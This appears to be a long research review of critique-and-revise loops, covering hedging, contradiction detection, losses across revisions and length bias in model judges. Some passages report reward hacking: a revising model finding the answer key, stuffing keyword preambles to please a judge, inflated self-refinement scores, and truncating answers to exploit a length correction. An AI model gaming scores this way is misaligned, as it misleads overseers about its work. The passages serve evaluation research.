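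It is also unclear whether the extra hedges made the reports worse. A panel of five models rated the reports from the teams with a powerful manager as less concise (3.98 against 4.18 out of 5) and slightly less useful (4.62 against 4.72). Agachan and colleagues conclude that the writer responded to criticism by making less definite claims. But each team had a critic with a tool that checked claims against the product data and labelled some as unverified. Softening an unverified claim is sensible, and the researchers acknowledge that their word list can't distinguish justified doubt from evasion.

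The judges may also simply dislike hedges. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested this with 504 papers and three models acting as peer reviewers: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Adding hedges to confidently worded versions of the papers, using dictionaries and simple rules, consistently lowered the review scores. These rules don't check whether a claim deserves a hedge, so a low score from a model is weak evidence that the hedge was unjustified. When two people compared 20 pairs of the laptop reports, their choices split almost evenly, with 21 of 39 favouring the report from the team without forced revision, excluding ties.

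Other kinds of rewriting remove hedges. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of repeated paraphrasing, gives an example from a chest X-ray report. The original says there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (small build-ups of fluid around the lungs). A later version says they "may be present", and a still later one says they "are present". The caveat ratio would improve at the last step, when a possible finding becomes a definite one. To prevent this, *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for drafting scientific papers, rejects any revision that removes an uncertainty label without the human author's approval.

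Experts also add hedges when they correct a model's work. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI-drafted medical notes with the final versions. Clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381 in the passages they replaced. They knew the patients, so some of the added hedges probably corrected drafts that were too confident, although we can't tell how many from the counts.

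### How expressed doubt affects readers

A hedge that matches real uncertainty makes a text more accurate. If seven in ten of a company's pending payments arrive the next day, the message "Your payment will arrive tomorrow" is wrong three times in ten. Adding "probably" makes it a fair description of what the company knows.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether such wording helps readers. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from three language models, all now old, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They then measured calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy, by sorting the judgements into groups with similar confidence:

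calibration error = Σ (share of judgements in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose readers are 90% confident in 50 answers, of which 30 are right, and 50% confident in another 50, of which 25 are right. The error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.15.

The other measure, discrimination, was how well readers' confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. It uses the same scale as the slop classifiers' AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. Readers given the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own internal probabilities, which the readers couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

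Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations and whether they described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words. Readers were less confident when the wording was less certain. They were more confident when the explanation was longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest). If a loop lengthens its text every round, readers may therefore trust the result more without having better grounds for it.

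The researchers also estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgements in which a reader had happened to see the matching version, and both calibration and discrimination were better than with the ordinary explanations. Because they simulated this from existing responses, a new experiment with matched wording would be stronger evidence.

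In the multiple-choice experiments, readers gave their own answers too, and matching the wording didn't make these more accurate. Most readers lacked the expertise to do better than the model. Readers chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone with no other source to consult, though a billing customer can ask to speak to a person.

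### When a caveat earns its place

A caveat is worth keeping if it would bring the reader's confidence closer to the truth or lead to a better decision. The reader experiments suggest that changing a belief or action is not enough, because longer explanations also changed readers' beliefs, but only by making them more confident.

By this standard, a hedge on every claim can fail even when readers are too confident overall. In the calibration example above, a general warning that lowered confidence by 15 points on every answer would leave readers 75% confident in the first group and 35% confident in the second. The error would still be 0.15, and readers would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A hedge on only the first group that lowered confidence there to 60% would reduce the error to zero.

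To test a caveat, researchers can show a text to two groups of readers, one with the caveat and one without, then ask both how likely the claim is and what they would do. If the text is a set of instructions for an assistant, they can run the assistant on the same cases with and without the caveat. The cases for "Note that records may sometimes be out of date" should include both stale and current records. The sentence might help the assistant catch 5 out of 10 stale records but make it doubt 20 out of 90 current ones. Whether to keep it would depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

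"Where appropriate" is easier to judge. The instructions should name any cases in which the assistant should not rely on the record. If there are none, the phrase can only make the assistant less likely to follow the rule.

The test must include readers to whom the caveat applies. A warning that a medicine is dangerous with blood thinners is irrelevant to most patients. A small random sample might contain nobody who takes blood thinners, in which case deleting the warning would appear harmless.

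## How are contradictions found as a text grows?

In draft 2 of the billing instructions, the rule to always give an answer conflicts with the rule to hand customers over when the record doesn't show the answer. To find contradictions like this, a checker has to compare each unit with every other unit, so the number of comparisons grows much faster than the text.

### Contradictions, conflicts and reversals

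Two statements contradict each other if they can't both be true. In *CONTRADOC*, Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) sort contradictions into eight kinds, including negation, mismatched numbers, incompatible relationships and inconsistent opinions. Some are clear from the words alone, such as one statement that a woman donated a kidney and another that she never did. Others depend on outside knowledge. If a text places the same road in New York and in California, the reader has to know that it doesn't run through both.

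Two instructions conflict if there is a case in which both apply and no action satisfies both. "Refund any fee under £10" and "Never refund a late fee" conflict because both apply to a late fee of £5, though this is easy to miss when reading them. "Transfer customers before noon" and "Never transfer customers after noon" don't conflict, despite their opposed wording, because no chat meets both conditions.

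A reversal occurs when a later draft denies or drops something that an earlier draft established. The later draft may still be internally consistent. Suppose a critic notices the conflict in draft 2, and the model resolves it by rewriting the handover rule to read "If the record does not show the answer, say so and give your best estimate." The number of conflicts falls from one to zero and the text is two words shorter, but the instructions are worse because customers now get guesses about their bills.

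### Testing units in pairs

The usual way to find contradictions within a draft has four steps.

1. Split the draft into units.
2. Pair each unit with every other unit. With n units, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, half as many as the comparisons for entailment, because contradiction has no direction.
3. Test each pair. A natural-language-inference model labels two statements as entailment, contradiction or neither. A prompted language model can instead look for a case in which two instructions clash.
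4. Confirm each flagged pair by constructing the case in which both units cannot hold.

Draft 2 has six distinct units, which make 15 pairs, and one pair conflicts over missing answers. A suitable test case is a customer who asks about a £12 fee that the record doesn't explain. The assistant could try to obey both rules by inventing an explanation and then handing her over, but that would break the rule to answer from the record. A strict checker might flag a conflict with that rule too. Both flags come from the same new sentence and the same case, so it makes sense to count them as one conflict.

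The third step can combine the two types of model, as *LegalWiz* (2025) does for legal documents. A fast filter selects pairs, and an inference model labels them. A pair goes on to a prompted model if the inference model labels it a contradiction or has a confidence of 0.7 or less. The system then weights each model's verdict by its confidence. If the inference model finds a contradiction with a confidence of 0.6 and the prompted model finds none with a confidence of 0.9, the combined score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 0.4. Sending only some pairs to the prompted model saves computation, but the system doesn't recheck contradictions that the inference model misses with a confidence above 0.7.

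### Why the number of flags rises with length

Suppose that a test wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs:

| Distinct units | Pairs | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 18 |
| 120 | 7,140 | 71 |

Doubling the units roughly quadruples the false alarms. If the sixty-unit text contains one real conflict and the test finds it, about 18 of the 19 flags are false alarms. The raw number of flags would therefore rise each round as the text grows, even if the revisions introduced no conflicts. Real conflicts can also increase, since each new unit can contradict any existing one.

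Dividing the number of conflicts by the number of pairs can mislead, because one conflict is 6.7% of 15 pairs but only 0.06% of 1,770, and it may do the same damage in both texts. It is better to report the number of confirmed conflicts, the case that triggers each one, and the number of units and pairs tested. The false-alarm rate should come from a trial on text that people have already checked.

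A critique-and-revise loop can also avoid most of the tests, because each round only needs to check pairs that include a new or changed unit. Adding three units to a sixty-unit text creates 183 new pairs, and testing them produces about two false alarms. Retesting the whole text would mean checking 1,953 pairs and would produce about 20.

### Asking a model to check the whole text

A model can also search an entire document for contradictions without a list of pairs. Li and colleagues tested this on news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles of up to 2,200 tokens. They planted one contradiction in each of 449 documents and used 442 documents without contradictions for comparison. GPT-4 wrote the planted sentences, and human annotators checked them.

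GPT-4's success at finding the contradictions depended heavily on the question:

| Task for GPT-4 | Success on documents with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Say whether the document contradicts itself | 8.0% |
| Say whether it does and quote the evidence | 35.6% |
| Pick the five likeliest sentences, knowing that there is a contradiction | 70.2% |
| Find the sentence that contradicts a given sentence | 77.2% |

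In the last two tasks, GPT-4 is told that a contradiction exists, so they don't measure how often it would raise a false alarm. But the last one resembles the task in a critique-and-revise loop, where the new sentences are already known. Asking whether anything contradicts a particular new sentence will probably work better than asking whether the whole draft is consistent.

In a sample of 150 documents, half of them with a planted contradiction, human readers identified and located 27% of the contradictions and GPT-4 located 35%. Only one person read each document, so a second reader might have caught more.

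When GPT-4 picked five sentences, it found 88% of the contradictions involving numbers and 85% of those involving negation, but only 50% of those involving emotions. Length made little difference, but 2,200 tokens is only a few pages, so this is weak evidence about long reports.

GPT-4o, a later model, found more contradictions but also raised many false alarms. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on the same documents in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. It flagged about 79% of those with a contradiction and about 30% of those without. If one document in ten contained a contradiction, only about 23% of the flagged documents would have one. GPT-4o is now old, and current models may do better.

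A model that flags a contradiction must also identify the right sentences. Tan and colleagues note that a model could always include the planted sentence by quoting the entire document. They therefore also measure evidence precision, the share of quoted sentences that are part of the known contradiction. Quoting all of a 38-sentence document, which is about the average length, would include the one planted sentence but give a precision of only 1/38, or 2.6%.

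The paper's best method deletes the quoted sentences from the document and asks the model again, until the model finds nothing more. The model then filters the collected sentences. This improves the evidence, but the model has to keep at least one sentence, so it can't correct the mistake of flagging a consistent document.

### Conflicts in real instructions

Coding agents, models that write and change software with little supervision, usually read a project's instruction file at the start of each session. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) audited these files in 100 popular open-source projects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged conflicts in 28 files, and one of the researchers confirmed 16 of them (57%). One of the confirmed files named two different folders for new components. The researcher checked only the flagged files, so the model may have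 missed other conflicts.

Longer files were more likely to contain a conflict. The published percentages imply that 13 of the 42 files with at least 200 lines had a confirmed conflict (31%), compared with 3 of the 58 shorter files (5%). False alarms from the model can't easily explain this difference, because a person confirmed each conflict. But longer files may come from larger projects with more authors, so the audit doesn't show that length caused the conflicts.

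In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the built-in instructions of the coding agent Claude Code from February 2026. Mason divided the 1,490 lines into 56 blocks and wrote five rules for detecting interference between them. Checking every block against every block under every rule would take 56 × 56 × 5, or 15,680, tests. Filtering out blocks with unrelated topics or unsuitable types of instruction reduced this to 100 to 200.

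Such a filter can also discard real conflicts. One rule in the instructions for another agent, Gemini CLI, requires an explanation before each tool use, and another limits output to fewer than three lines. A filter might treat explanations and output length as separate topics, but an agent that needs several tools can't follow both rules.

Mason counted four direct contradictions in Claude Code's instructions, all with a similar cause. General instructions required the agent to always use a to-do list tool, but the instructions for saving and submitting code forbade it. Mason concludes that the agent must break one of the rules, though a sensible reader might treat the ban as an exception. A single change, limiting the general rule to other kinds of work, would probably resolve all four contradictions, so the count overstates the number of repairs needed.

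Thirteen other findings were rules that appeared in two or three places with slightly different wording. The duplicates were mostly harmless at the time, but editing only one copy of a rule could create a conflict.

Mason also had several language models read the instructions of three coding agents and note anything interesting, not only contradictions. The models reported 116 findings for Claude Code, 21 for Gemini CLI and 15 for Codex CLI. That is 7.8, 8.6 and 5.0 findings per 100 lines, so the longest instructions had the most findings but not the highest rate. Even this comparison is unreliable, because the models made ten passes over Claude Code's instructions and only two or three over each of the others. In a correction from October 2026, Mason acknowledges that nobody recorded a human verdict on each finding, so the share that were real is unknown.

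### What revisions lose

Checking only the latest draft can't reveal what was lost from earlier ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*. They asked five research agents, which search the web and write long reports, to revise them in response to simulated feedback. Each research question had a list of points that a good report should cover, and a language model scored each point as absent, partly covered or fully covered before and after the revision.

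break rate = points whose score fell / points at least partly covered before

If a report covers ten points and three of them score lower after revision, the break rate is 30%. A point counts as broken whether it disappears or only loses some detail.

The agents made more than 90% of the requested changes on average, but they also damaged other parts of their reports. When the feedback asked for missing content, the average break rate was 31%. When it asked only for a change of format, which shouldn't have affected the content, the rate was 21%. When the agents just had to reflect on the report and revise it, the rate was 13%.

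Some of these breaks may reflect inconsistent scoring. The break rate counts falls but not rises, so random changes in the judge's scores would make it positive even for an unchanged report. Scoring the same report twice would measure this effect. Random variation is less likely to explain why four of the five agents also covered less of the list overall after feedback that named a specific omission.

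The agents also lost earlier corrections. After one revision, the agent from the search company Perplexity had satisfied 90% of the feedback. After three revisions, it fully covered only 66% of all the points requested so far, although it could still see the earlier feedback.

Rewriting an entire report creates many opportunities for such losses. One of these agents, LangChain's Open Deep Research, repeats its planning and research and writes a new report on every turn, according to *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026). In Chen and colleagues' tests, it had the highest break rate after requests for content (39%) but the lowest after open-ended reflection (9%), so full rewriting can't be the whole explanation.

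Having a separate model with a search tool do the revision reduced the break rate after content requests from 30% to 11% for OpenAI's agent, and from 26% to 10% for an agent called DR Tulu. It helped much less with format requests, and it left both agents' citations less accurate after content requests. Asking for several missing points at once led to fewer breaks than asking for one.

#### Damage over twenty edits

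In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested a longer series of edits on documents from 52 professional fields. They paired each edit with one that should undo it. In one task, a model split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merged the files in a separate session. A perfect model would recover the original ledger.

Software for each field compared the recovered document with the original by content, not wording. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g would lower the score, but writing 0.2 kg would not. After ten such pairs, or twenty edits, the three best of 19 models had these scores:

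| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a loss of at least 10 points in one pair of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |

Large failures in a few rounds caused about 80% of the damage, so an average over many rounds would not show when a document went wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest models more often kept an item but got it wrong, which a count of units would not reveal.

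The damage was also greater in longer documents. After twenty edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. A loop that lengthens a text may therefore make later revisions riskier. But these edits reorganised whole documents, which is harder than correcting a few listed faults, so the scores don't predict the losses in an ordinary critique-and-revise loop.

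A simple check in such a loop is to list the units in each draft and record whether the next draft keeps, changes or drops them. The best-estimate version of the billing instructions drops one of draft 2's six units, the handover, a loss of 17%. Dropping "Be careful to be accurate" would also be a 17% loss but would do no harm, so someone still has to judge whether each loss matters.

### How much harm does one conflict do?

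The two instruction audits didn't measure what agents did when rules conflicted. Anthropic's documentation, which dos Santos and colleagues quote, warns that Claude may choose between contradictory rules arbitrarily. If so, the same instructions could produce different behaviour in similar cases.

Mason argues that an agent following contradictory instructions can't also detect the contradiction, because it smooths over the problem to continue. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) provides evidence against this as a general claim. It found that coding agents followed an outdated description of a project's code even when they recognised that the code contradicted it. The conflict was between a text and the outside world rather than between two rules, but it shows that noticing a contradiction doesn't necessarily prevent harm. The proposed remedy adds one sentence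 to the agent's instructions, so a useful fix can make a text longer.

For the billing assistant, the harm depends on how often the conflict arises and what the assistant does then:

harmful replies = chats × share in which both rules apply × share of those in which the assistant follows the wrong rule

Suppose the record lacks the answer in 5% of chats, and the assistant invents one in 40% of those. A single ten-word sentence would then cause 20 invented answers per 1,000 chats. A text with five conflicts that almost never arise could do less harm.

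An experiment could estimate the last figure by running the assistant with three sets of instructions: draft 0, draft 0 with the sentence about always giving an answer, and draft 0 with a harmless sentence of the same length. The harmless sentence separates the effect of the conflict from the effect of extra words. As with caveats, the test needs plenty of relevant cases, which here are questions that the record can't answer. It should also try the conflicting rules in both orders, in case the assistant tends to follow whichever comes last.

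The harm to human readers depends partly on whether they notice the contradiction. A reader who sees two different figures for the same cost can check which is right, but one who sees only the wrong figure may act on it. In the test by Li and colleagues, people missed most contradictions even when they were looking for them.

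## How can usefulness be measured separately from length?

Measuring a draft's usefulness requires defining its job and testing the draft on it, because counts of conflicts, hedges and repeats don't show whether the draft does that job. The definition should name the reader, the task and what counts as success. For the billing instructions, success means that the assistant answers from the record when it can, and otherwise tells the customer that it can't and passes them to a person. For a report, it might mean that a manager can find the cost of a project and decide whether to fund it. It is best to write the definition before round 1, because afterwards it is tempting to define success as whatever the loop improved.

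### Testing and asking readers

The most direct way to measure usefulness is to test what readers can do with the text. One group reads draft 0 and another reads the latest draft. Both groups answer the same questions, and the researcher records how many answers are right and how long they took. Some questions should require readers to find a fact, and others to act on it, such as by choosing the right form. If a revision moves the key figure from page 1 to page 9, readers may still find it but take three times as long, and measuring accuracy alone would not detect this.

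Reader tests are expensive because each draft needs new readers, since anyone who has already taken the test may remember the answers. With one question per reader, it takes about 200 readers per draft to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90% correct. Asking each reader several questions reduces that number. Even so, few people could afford to run the test after every round, so it makes more sense to compare draft 0 with the final draft.

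A blind comparison, in which people judge two drafts without knowing which came later, is cheaper because it needs no test questions. It still needs several raters, since even the copy editors who judged slop agreed little better than chance on whole texts. If three people each spend ten minutes on each of six drafts, the work takes three hours in total and costs $75 per text at $25 an hour. The main weakness is that people report which draft they like, and they can like a draft without learning more from it.

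### Checklists written before the loop starts

A checklist breaks usefulness into yes-or-no questions that a model can answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides checklists for 1,000 problems in 11 fields, with an average of 9.9 questions each. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the questions and judged 96.1% of them appropriate. GPT-4.1 used the checklists to mark answers from 34 models, each of which could revise its first answer up to four times.

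When the models weren't told what to fix, the share of GPT-5's answers that satisfied every question rose only from 27.5% to 29.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 29.5% to 31.3%. This measure is strict, since an answer that improves from satisfying five of ten questions to nine gets no credit. When the models were told which questions they had failed, GPT-5 reached 79.0% and Gemini 94.7%.

These higher scores don't measure usefulness independently, because the same checklist guided both the criticism and the scoring. In another test, Lee and colleagues revealed only half of each checklist. The models handled the questions they had seen well but struggled with the rest. Anyone running a loop can likewise hide half of the checklist from the critic and check whether the text improves on that half too.

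Marking costs much less than writing good questions. Marking Gemini's unaided revisions cost about four cents and took 51 seconds per problem. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle conversations about health, uses about 48,000 criteria written by doctors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The same article reports that GPT-4.1's marks agreed with doctors' marks about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

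A checklist that lists only things to include favours long texts, which have more chances to include them. Draft 2 of the billing instructions would pass any such checklist that draft 0 passes, because it keeps every word of draft 0. The checklist also needs questions about what to leave out, such as "Are the instructions free of any rule that forces an answer when the record has none?" HealthBench has some criteria of this kind. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) mentions avoiding technical jargon, along with response length and level of detail.

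### Running the instructions

Instructions for a model are easier to test than prose, because the model can follow each draft on the same cases. Stroganov (2026) used a version of this method in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, generating new answers under an old and a new set of instructions and having a model compare them blind. Most of the work is in writing realistic cases, running them and checking the replies.

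The loop must not have access to the test cases or the correct answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes loops in which the model revising a system found the answer key. Those runs scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. In another case, the judge favoured certain keywords, so the model changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a stock preamble full of them. The score rose although the preamble added no meaning, so the measure itself had caused bloat.

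Longer instructions can produce shorter replies, so the two lengths should be measured separately. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of several models that answers clinicians' questions. Its developers added instructions that set a target length and listed what to cut and what never to cut, such as drug doses. The average reply shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789. A growth factor for the instructions would have reflected only the added text, not the shorter replies.

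### The deletion test

All of these methods can compare whole drafts. The deletion test applies them to a single passage, by removing it and checking whether usefulness falls. For the billing instructions, it could work like this:

1. Collect test chats for every situation that the passage might affect.
2. Run the assistant on them with the complete draft.
3. Remove the passage, change nothing else, and run the same chats again.
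4. Compare the results separately for each situation.

The following invented results give the percentage of chats that the assistant handled correctly, assuming 1,000 chats of each type. When the record is out of date or has no answer, handling a chat correctly means passing the customer to a person.

| Sentence removed from draft 2 | Record is current | Record is out of date | Record has no answer |
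|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| "Be careful to be accurate." | 90 | 31 | 59 |
| "Note that records may sometimes be out of date." | 96 | 10 | 60 |
| "Always give the customer an answer before ending the chat." | 90 | 30 | 95 |
| "Where appropriate, rely on the account record when answering billing questions." | 92 | 30 | 61 |

Removing "Be careful to be accurate" makes no clear difference, since chance can easily change these figures by two or three points. The sentence is therefore probably bloat. The test could still have missed a small benefit, and a test with only 20 chats would have missed even a fairly large benefit.

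The caveat about outdated records improves replies when the record is outdated but worsens them when it is current. If the three types of chat count equally, removing the caveat lowers the average share of correct replies from 60% to 55%. But if 90% of chats involve a current record and 5% belong to each of the other types, removing it raises the share from 85.5% to 89.9%. The test should therefore weight each type of chat by how often it occurs.

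The test also only compares including the caveat with leaving it out. The 17-word rule suggested earlier, which passes customers to a person if they report an outdated record, might work better than either, but that would need a separate test.

Removing the rule to always give an answer raises correct replies from 60% to 95% when the record has no answer. The rule is therefore worse than bloat, because the instructions work better without it.

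Removing the hedged restatement makes little difference, because draft 0's opening instruction is still there. Removing only the opening instruction might also make little difference, because the restatement is still there. An editor who tested each sentence separately could therefore conclude that neither is necessary and delete both, leaving the assistant with no instruction to use the record. After each deletion, the next test should start from the shortened text.

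Testing every combination of sentences quickly becomes impractical, because four sentences can be kept or removed in 16 ways and twenty in more than a million. It is more realistic to test sentences together only when they overlap or conflict. With human readers, each deletion has to be tested on a fresh group of people, so it makes sense to test only the passages that look most doubtful.

### A judge inside the loop

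Many revision loops use the critic's own score to measure usefulness, which takes almost no extra computation. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a score stays close to human judgement. "Reward hacking" means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

Pan and colleagues started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model judged the essay, giving written feedback and scores out of 10, and another copy rewrote it. Each copy could see either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations and, with 23 essays, 92 series of drafts. They ran all 92 once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4, both now long out of date.

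They also hired 23 human raters at $25 an hour. All were native English speakers who taught a humanities subject or had a humanities degree or similar background. Before starting, they all rated essays of known quality in a trial. Three people rated each essay, using the same criteria as the models. No rater saw two essays from the same series, so they couldn't reward an essay for improving on the previous draft. For each model, the revised essays alone needed 1,380 human ratings.

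When the loop used GPT-3.5, its judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the revised essays much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay separately, without the loop's history, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. So GPT-3.5 being a poor judge of essays can't fully explain the inflated scores.

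The criteria were grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, and style. The judge and the humans agreed that the essays' grammar and punctuation kept improving. On the other three criteria, the human scores either stopped rising after the first round or fell in the last few rounds. A plausible explanation is that the editor could keep correcting errors but soon ran out of ways to make someone else's life story more interesting.

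GPT-4 showed less of the problem. Its scores were also higher than the human scores, especially in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose towards the end instead of falling.

The gap was significant for GPT-3.5 when the judge and the writer could see the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three rounds instead of one. It was not significant when one saw more rounds than the other. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. They didn't test a judge and a writer based on different models, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from the shared history rather than the shared model. They also compared scores, not lengths, so the experiment shows that a critic can approve useless revisions but not that those revisions were bloated.

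### Newer models as judges

The closest recent study is *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026). Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, wrote data analysis projects and revised them twice. Each model also graded every model's work, including its own, on 26 criteria. The average score within this grading and revision loop rose from 59% to 76%.

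Models scored their own final projects about 9 percentage points higher than other models did. That gap could be a constant preference for their own work, so it doesn't show that judges became more generous over the rounds, as GPT-3.5 did. People didn't rate the revised projects, so the main finding of Pan and colleagues remains untested on these models.

When a grader scored the same final project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the change in scores between rounds was within this noise. For the six writers other than Claude Haiku 4.5, the criticism seems to have contributed little. Outside graders gave their projects an average of 78% after revision with feedback, and 74% when the writers had the same extra time but no feedback.

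Alexander also checked, without using a judge, whether each project's code ran and produced a finished paper. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, 17 of 21 first versions ran, but only 12 final versions did. Its average score in the loop still rose, as did every other model's. The final papers may have been better in other ways, but a project's user needs its code to run.

Two other studies are more favourable to model judges. In *LLM Review* (2026), a model's average scores for creative writing differed from human ratings by at most 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 5, though such close averages could still hide a gap that grows from round to round. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), answers became wordier when a model kept revising without a judge, and answer 9 beat answer 6 in only 40% of comparisons. When a judge could reject revisions, answer 4 always beat answer 0, but some of this success came from selection,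 because a run reached answer 4 only if the judge had approved every revision.

### Why longer answers win

Even a judge outside the loop may favour the longer draft. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this preference in AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judge compares answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. They told one version of GPT-4 to be either concise or as detailed as possible, then compared the results with its ordinary answers. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%.

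People can have this bias too. Dubois and colleagues cite earlier evidence that length affects human judgements of quality, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at recognising right answers. But the bias isn't universal, since raters in Gooding and colleagues' study preferred documents with smaller insertions.

To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues estimate how much it contributes to the judge's choices. For a new answer *m* and a baseline answer *b* to instruction *x*, the formula is:

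P(m wins) = logistic[(θ<sub>m</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub>) + φ × tanh((L<sub>m</sub> − L<sub>b</sub>) / s) + (ψ<sub>m</sub> − ψ<sub>b</sub>) × γ<sub>x</sub>]

The first term is the difference between the two models that length doesn't explain. In the second term, L is length, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so an extra 100 words matter less when one answer is already much longer. The third term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), turns z, the sum of the three terms, into a probability.

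After fitting the formula to the judge's choices, they set the length term to zero and average over all the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θ<sub>m</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub>) + (ψ<sub>m</sub> − ψ<sub>b</sub>) × γ<sub>x</sub>]

The length-adjusted win rate estimates how often the new answers would have won if both answers had been equally long. The adjustment raised the concise answers' win rate from 22.9% to 41.9% and lowered the detailed answers' from 64.3% to 51.6%. Across models, it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase could be chance (p = 0.07), and the voters may themselves favour long answers.

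The correction can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The formula attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting the length term lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

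For a critique-and-revise loop, *m* would be the revised draft and *b* would be draft 0. The formula works for AlpacaEval because a model's answers vary in length relative to the baseline. If every revised draft is about twice as long as draft 0, the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of revision. One solution is to have the model write a shorter and a longer version of each draft and include both in the comparison.

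### Length-adjusted scores in practice

OpenAI has adopted a simpler correction for HealthBench. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more opportunities to satisfy the criteria and can raise a score without being more useful. OpenAI ran several models at different levels of wordiness to estimate how much the score rises with length, then subtracted that amount. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which applies the same method to a medical model, gives the formula:

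adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)

Here s is the original score, length is in characters, and c depends on the version of the test. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. On the main version of HealthBench, every extra 500 characters costs 2.99 points out of 100. The published results for five models were:

| Model | Mean length in characters | Original score | Adjusted score |
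|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

Adjusting scores for length moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last. On a harder version of the test, it also moves the medical model KMed-31B from ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol to behind it, with adjusted scores of 25.25 and 41.21. *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives mean lengths of about 4,100 characters for KMed-31B and 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which imply original scores of roughly 42 and 39.

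The penalty for 500 extra characters is 3.92 points on the harder version of HealthBench but only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. These figures measure how much length raises scores on each test, not how much a longer answer burdens a patient or doctor. If the extra text contains useful advice, the adjustment also removes some of the credit for that advice.

Giving extra points to every short answer is also questionable. In a sample of 525 answers, *MDIA* reports average scores of 0.47 for those under 2,000 characters, 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. The shortest answers left out necessary content. Length may have depended on the question, so these averages don't identify an ideal length.

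The reference length also matters. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a similar adjustment but sets the reference to the median length of ten models' answers, which was 1,151 characters for one group of questions. If all ten models became wordier, the median would rise with them and the typical answer would lose no points. For a critique-and-revise loop, the reference should therefore stay fixed, for example at the length of draft 0.

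### When the length itself is the harm

Correcting for length makes sense if length only misleads the judge. In bloated text, length can also hurt readers, who spend more time reading and may miss the important part. A length-controlled comparison estimates which draft readers would prefer if both were equally long, so it excludes this harm from the measurement along with the bias. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes users want an equal-length comparison.

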